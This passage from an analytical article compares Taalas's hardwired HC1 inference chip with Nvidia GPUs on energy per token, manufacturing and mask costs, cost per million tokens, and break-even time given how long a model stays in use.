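Using the GPUs' maximum power ratings overstates the gap somewhat, because a GPU serving one user spends most of its time waiting for memory and doesn't reach its maximum. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 461 watts on a B300 serving one user and 869 watts with sixteen. If an H200 with one user drew half its rated power, it would use about 1.5 joules per token, still 130 times as much as the HC1.

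Batching changes the comparison far more, because all the users in a batch share the energy used to read the weights. The next table uses full-batch results from Nvidia's test, which had 1,000-token prompts and answers, and from Lambda's interactive MLPerf test. It assumes that a GPU with a full batch draws its full rated power.

| Chip and load | Total throughput, tokens per second | Energy per answer token | Compared with the HC1 card |
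|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, one user | 16,960 | 12 mJ | |
| H200, one user | 230 | 3,040 mJ | 258 times as much |
| B200, one user | 353 | 2,830 mJ | 240 times as much |
| H200, full batch | 17,538 | 40 mJ | 3.4 times as much |
| B200, full batch | 31,948 | 31 mJ | 2.7 times as much |
| B200, MLPerf interactive | 16,094 | 62 mJ | 5.3 times as much |

The HC1's advantage over a B200 shrinks from 240-fold to between 3- and 5-fold. Counting the rest of the server helps the HC1 a little, because Nvidia's servers add more power per chip than Taalas's server does. With the whole server included, a B200 running a full batch uses 56 millijoules per token and the HC1 uses 15, a ratio of 3.8.

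Prefill, the processing of the prompt, could shrink the advantage further. The GPU throughputs include prefill time, whereas the HC1's 16,960 tokens per second cover only generating the answer. If the HC1 processes a prompt one token at a time, a 1,000-token prompt takes as much energy as a 1,000-token answer. Including the prompt's energy, each answer token then takes about 24 millijoules, and the B200 uses only 1.3 times as much. If the HC1 instead processes several prompt tokens at once, each at a different stage, the extra energy is negligible and the ratio remains 2.7.

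The HC1 may, however, be able to serve several people at once. With an 8-bit cache, seven users might fit on the chip, for a total of up to 119,000 tokens per second. If the card still drew 200 watts, it would use 1.7 millijoules per token, and a fully loaded B200 would use about 19 times as much. The card would probably draw more power with more users, though, unless Bajic's figure of 200 watts is for a fully loaded card. Taalas hasn't published the number of users per chip, so the energy per token can't be determined from its figures, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa also concluded.

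The HC1's 12 millijoules per token is believable for a chip that hardly moves its weights. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated a standard 8-bit arithmetic circuit in a 5-nanometre process and found that one multiplication and addition takes 246 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Llama 3.1 8B needs about 8 billion of these operations per token, so the arithmetic alone would take about 2 millijoules, a sixth of the HC1's total. The HC1 uses an older process, which raises the energy, but its weights have fewer bits, which lowers it. The B200 with a full batch uses about 16 times the energy of the arithmetic alone.

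Longer texts make batching less effective. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Qwen3-1.7B on the B300 with about 16,000 tokens of text per user. Going from one user to sixteen cut the energy per token from 994 to 347 millijoules, a factor of only 2.9. Each user's cache takes up about 1.9 gigabytes, while the model's file is 2.7 gigabytes, so much of the data the GPU reads is specific to one user and can't be shared. A chip that stores the cache next to its arithmetic circuits should have a larger advantage with texts this long. The HC1's public service can't be used to test this, because it stops at 6,144 tokens.

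A full batch also saves energy but makes each user wait longer for tokens. Manohararajah and Thangarasa account for both effects by multiplying the energy per token by the time between a user's tokens, a measure that chip designers have used since the 1990s. For the HC1, the product is 12 millijoules × 0.059 milliseconds, or about 0.7. For the B200 in MLPerf's interactive test, it is up to 62 × 30, or about 1,900, since each user may have to wait 30 milliseconds for the next token. The HC1 is therefore up to 2,700 times better on this measure. An operator whose customers are happy with 33 tokens per second has no reason to pay for the extra speed and would compare only the energy per token.

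### What it costs to make the chip

Taalas saves money by building the HC1 without expensive parts that are common in large AI systems. Bajic lists high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging, 3D stacking, liquid cooling and high-speed connections between chips. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, says HBM and the packaging that joins it to the processor make up significant fractions of the cost of a GPU's parts. It also notes that people who run large models often have to buy extra GPUs just to hold the weights, even if the arithmetic circuits stay mostly idle. Taalas's customers would have that problem too, because a larger model needs more HC1 chips.

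The silicon is probably cheap. About 60 chips of the HC1's size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If TSMC charged $10,000 for a wafer in its 6-nanometre process (an assumption, since such prices are confidential), each chip would cost about $170, or twice that if half failed. The circuit board, testing and a share of the server would add to this cost.

Taalas has not published a cost breakdown, so outsiders can't check the factor of 20. If a card cost $500 to make, the comparison system would have to cost $10,000. A factor of 20 looks easy to reach for one chip compared with Cerebras, which uses 75 times as many transistors, as Techzine points out, and a more advanced process. Bajic also promises an "order-of-magnitude reduction in total system cost", which is a factor of 10. The two numbers are compatible if 20 refers to the card and 10 to a complete system, but he doesn't explain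 the difference.

Development is a separate expense. Taalas spent $30 million to bring out its first product, which heise online calls very little for a chip with 53 billion transistors. This would add $3,000 to each card if Taalas sold 10,000 cards, but only $100 if it sold 300,000. The Next Platform thinks orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million chips could make sense. The guaranteed part of AMD's purchase price, roughly $1.5 billion, would add $1,500 to each card if AMD wanted to earn it back over a million cards.

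Every new model brings new fixed costs. Kharya of Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the chips would cost $10 million. The ratio can't hold for small models, because the chips for a model that cost $3 million to train would then cost $30,000, which would hardly cover the masks needed to make them.

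*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* gives a more detailed cost estimate for a different design, which builds GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, into 16 chips in a 5-nanometre process. The first version would cost $184 million, and a later version with new weights would cost $44.3 million, or $2.8 million per chip. A full set of masks costs around $30 million in that process, so 16 sets would cost $480 million. The design avoids most of this cost because 60 of about 70 layers are the same on all the chips, and the weights are in upper layers that don't need the most expensive masks.

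Taalas changes only two mask layers per model and uses an older process. If the $2.8 million paid for ten new layers, two would cost about $0.6 million per chip design. That is affordable for a model that fits on one chip. Taalas's simulation of DeepSeek R1 used 30 chips, for which the masks alone would cost about $17 million.

### Prices and the cost of a million tokens

Taalas never announced a price for the HC1. It offered access to its own service but hadn't put the card on general sale when AMD bought the company. The only public cost figure is therefore the cost per token that Taalas calculated itself.

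The Next Platform published a Taalas chart in which Taalas hardware has much lower costs and shorter waits than the B200 on both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1. The Kaitchup lists Taalas's costs as about 0.75 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.6 cents for the simulated DeepSeek R1 system, which are probably the same figures as in the chart.

An HC1 running continuously generates 61 million tokens an hour. At Taalas's figure of 0.75 cents per million, those tokens cost 46 cents, or about $4,000 over a year. That has to cover the card, its share of the server and the electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the card's 250 watts would cost 2 cents an hour, about 4% of the total. A $4,000 card would have to run continuously for about a year to bring the cost down to Taalas's figure, and a $12,000 card for just over three years.

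By the same calculation, a DeepSeek R1 system running at 12,000 tokens per second and 7.6 cents per million tokens earns back $3.28 an hour. That is 11 cents for each of its 30 chips, a quarter of the figure for the HC1. Taalas may expect its second-generation chips to be that much cheaper, but it more likely simulated several users at once. With about four users at full speed, the cost per chip would match the HC1's. A chain of 30 chips can serve them all because each chip can work on a different user's token.

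Taalas's estimated cost of 0.75 cents is far below the prices that customers pay for the same model. CloudPrice, a site that tracks cloud costs, lists output prices from 5 cents per million tokens at LlamaGate to 22 cents at Vercel, with Cerebras at 10. Trevor Fox's *Llama 3.1 8B Instant API Pricing Calculator* lists Groq at 8 cents in July 2026. The Kaitchup divides Cerebras's selling price of 10 cents by Taalas's estimated cost and calls the HC1 13 times cheaper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a selling price also has to cover idle hardware, staff and profit, as Taalas's would.

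A fairer comparison uses the cost of owning a GPU. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* estimates what each token costs a very large cloud company. On a B200, a million tokens of Llama 3.3 70B cost 9 cents when each user gets 65 tokens per second and 15 cents when each gets 97. On an H200, they cost 14 and 27 cents at the same speeds. At SemiAnalysis' throughput of about 6,000 tokens per second for a B200 on this model, these costs imply that a B200 costs roughly $2 an hour to own and run. The next table applies that hourly cost to Llama 3.1 8B.

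| Hardware and load | Cost per million tokens | Compared with Taalas's figure |
|---|---|---|
| HC1, Taalas's own figure | 0.75 cents | |
| B200, full batch, 1,000-token prompts and answers | 1.7 cents | 2.3 times as much |
| B200, MLPerf interactive | 3.5 cents | 4.6 times as much |
| B200, one user | 157 cents | 210 times as much |

As with energy, the HC1 is hundreds of times cheaper than a GPU that serves one person at a time and a few times cheaper than one that serves hundreds. A cloud company would use a B200 as the last row describes only for a customer who will pay a lot for speed.

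Tokens from a more capable model may also be worth more. Nvidia claims that a B200 can run GPT-OSS 120B for 2 cents per million tokens. This model is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, but as a mixture of experts it uses only 5.1 billion weights per token. Nvidia's claim is optimistic because it assumes 60,000 tokens per second per GPU, while Lambda's comparison of MLPerf results puts the B200 at just under 12,000 on the same model. At that speed and the same hourly cost, a million tokens would cost about 5 cents. Many customers would still prefer to pay that for the better model, since a million tokens is some 1,500 pages of text.

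The HC1's coarse rounding also affects the cost comparison. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company is a competitor, estimated its effect by asking Taalas's public service to continue the openings of public documents. They compared its choices with those of the original model and 35 quantized versions. By their estimate, the HC1's model is 14.6% worse at predicting text than the 16-bit original, which puts it at about the level of a model with 1.7 billion weights. If they are right, the fair cost comparison is with a GPU running a model a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Such a model needs much less arithmetic, but the cost on a GPU with a full batch wouldn't fall by a factor of five, because the cache for Qwen3-1.7B is almost as large per token as Llama's (about 117 kilobytes against 131). It could still fall far enough to eliminate most of the HC1's advantage.

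### A break-even example

A GPU can run a new model the day it comes out, and its owner pays nothing extra for the change. An HC1 is useless once nobody wants its model. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens the chips write before that happens:

cost per million tokens = (fixed cost of the model + cost of the cards + electricity) ÷ millions of tokens served

In this illustrative example, every input except the speed and power is an assumption. The fixed cost is $2 million, which covers the two masks, engineering and test runs for a model that fits on one chip. Each card costs $2,000, including its share of a server, and cannot be reused afterwards. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The card serves one user at a time and is busy half the day, so it generates 267 billion tokens a year. The alternative is a B200 at 2 cents per million tokens. That is only a little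 above its full-batch cost because other models' work can fill most of its idle time.

| Time in service | 100 cards | 1,000 cards | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16.5 cents | 3.1 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 1 year | 8.3 cents | 1.6 cents | 0.9 cents |
| 2 years | 4.2 cents | 0.8 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 4 years | 2.1 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

With 1,000 cards, the HC1's cost falls below the B200's 2 cents after about nine months. With 100 cards it takes more than four years, because the $2 million is spread over so few tokens. With 10,000 cards it takes five months. Adding more cards hardly helps, since recovering the $2,000 cost of each card takes about four and a half months in any case.

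The break-even time is sensitive to the assumptions. If the B200 were also idle half the time, its tokens would cost 3.5 cents, and 1,000 cards would break even after five months instead of nine. At a selling price of $10,000 per card, 1,000 cards would take more than two years to break even. If each card could serve four users at full speed and had enough work for all of them, they would break even in about two months.

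The calculation also leaves out the two months Taalas needs to turn a model into working cards. During that time, the customer has to rent GPUs or do without the model. If people use a model for a year, the wait takes up a sixth of that year.

### How long a model stays in use

Taalas's case depends on customers who keep using a model after newer ones appear. TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Bajic argued that the economics work if customers accept a model that is at least three months old. He cited the continued demand for old models such as GPT-3.5. But besides accepting an older model when the chips arrive, customers would have to keep using the chips afterward, for at least another four or five months in the example above.

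ServeTheHome makes a similar case with OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models. Companies built workflows around them and still use them, although better models of the same size now exist. The longer this steady demand lasts, the easier it is to justify specialized hardware. ITdaily adds that owners have little reason to replace a model that does one well-defined job well enough. The Next Platform argues that major model releases are becoming less frequent and that people grow attached to a model, citing the complaints when OpenAI moved its users to GPT-5.

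The objection is that models improve too fast for this. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* reports that new ones arrive almost monthly and quotes The Register's warning to buyers: "You better really love that model." ITdaily praises the chip but notes that a leading model can be outdated within six months. In the example, six months is too short for 1,000 cards and barely enough for 10,000. heise online doubts that the method will scale economically if every model needs its own chip. Fine-tuning with adapters can extend a chip's life, but it can't give an 8-billion-weight model the abilities of a much better successor.

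Llama 3.1 8B offers some evidence for both sides. Meta released it in July 2024, and Techzine notes that it was weak compared with the leading models even then. Groq was still selling access to it two years later, and CloudPrice lists five other providers. A chip made for it in the autumn of 2024 could therefore have been useful for nearly two years. But these providers now charge pennies per million tokens. At those prices, a customer saves little by switching to special hardware, and an operator needs an enormous number of requests to recover its fixed costs.

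*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units* estimates that, over three years, its proposed chips would deliver 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar as a group of H100 GPUs if the weights never changed, and 8.57 times as many if the owner remade the chips every year to update the model. Annual replacement would thus reduce the advantage by about a third. The design has not been built, however, and the estimate assumes enough demand to keep very fast hardware busy.

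The Next Web expects the buyers to be large AI labs and inference providers, which face different risks. A lab decides when to retire its own model, so it can commit to using its chips for, say, two years and set its prices accordingly. A company that hosts other people's open models can't control when demand for them ends. Its customers can leave for a better model the week it comes out, and the company can run that model on its GPUs but not on its existing HC1 cards.
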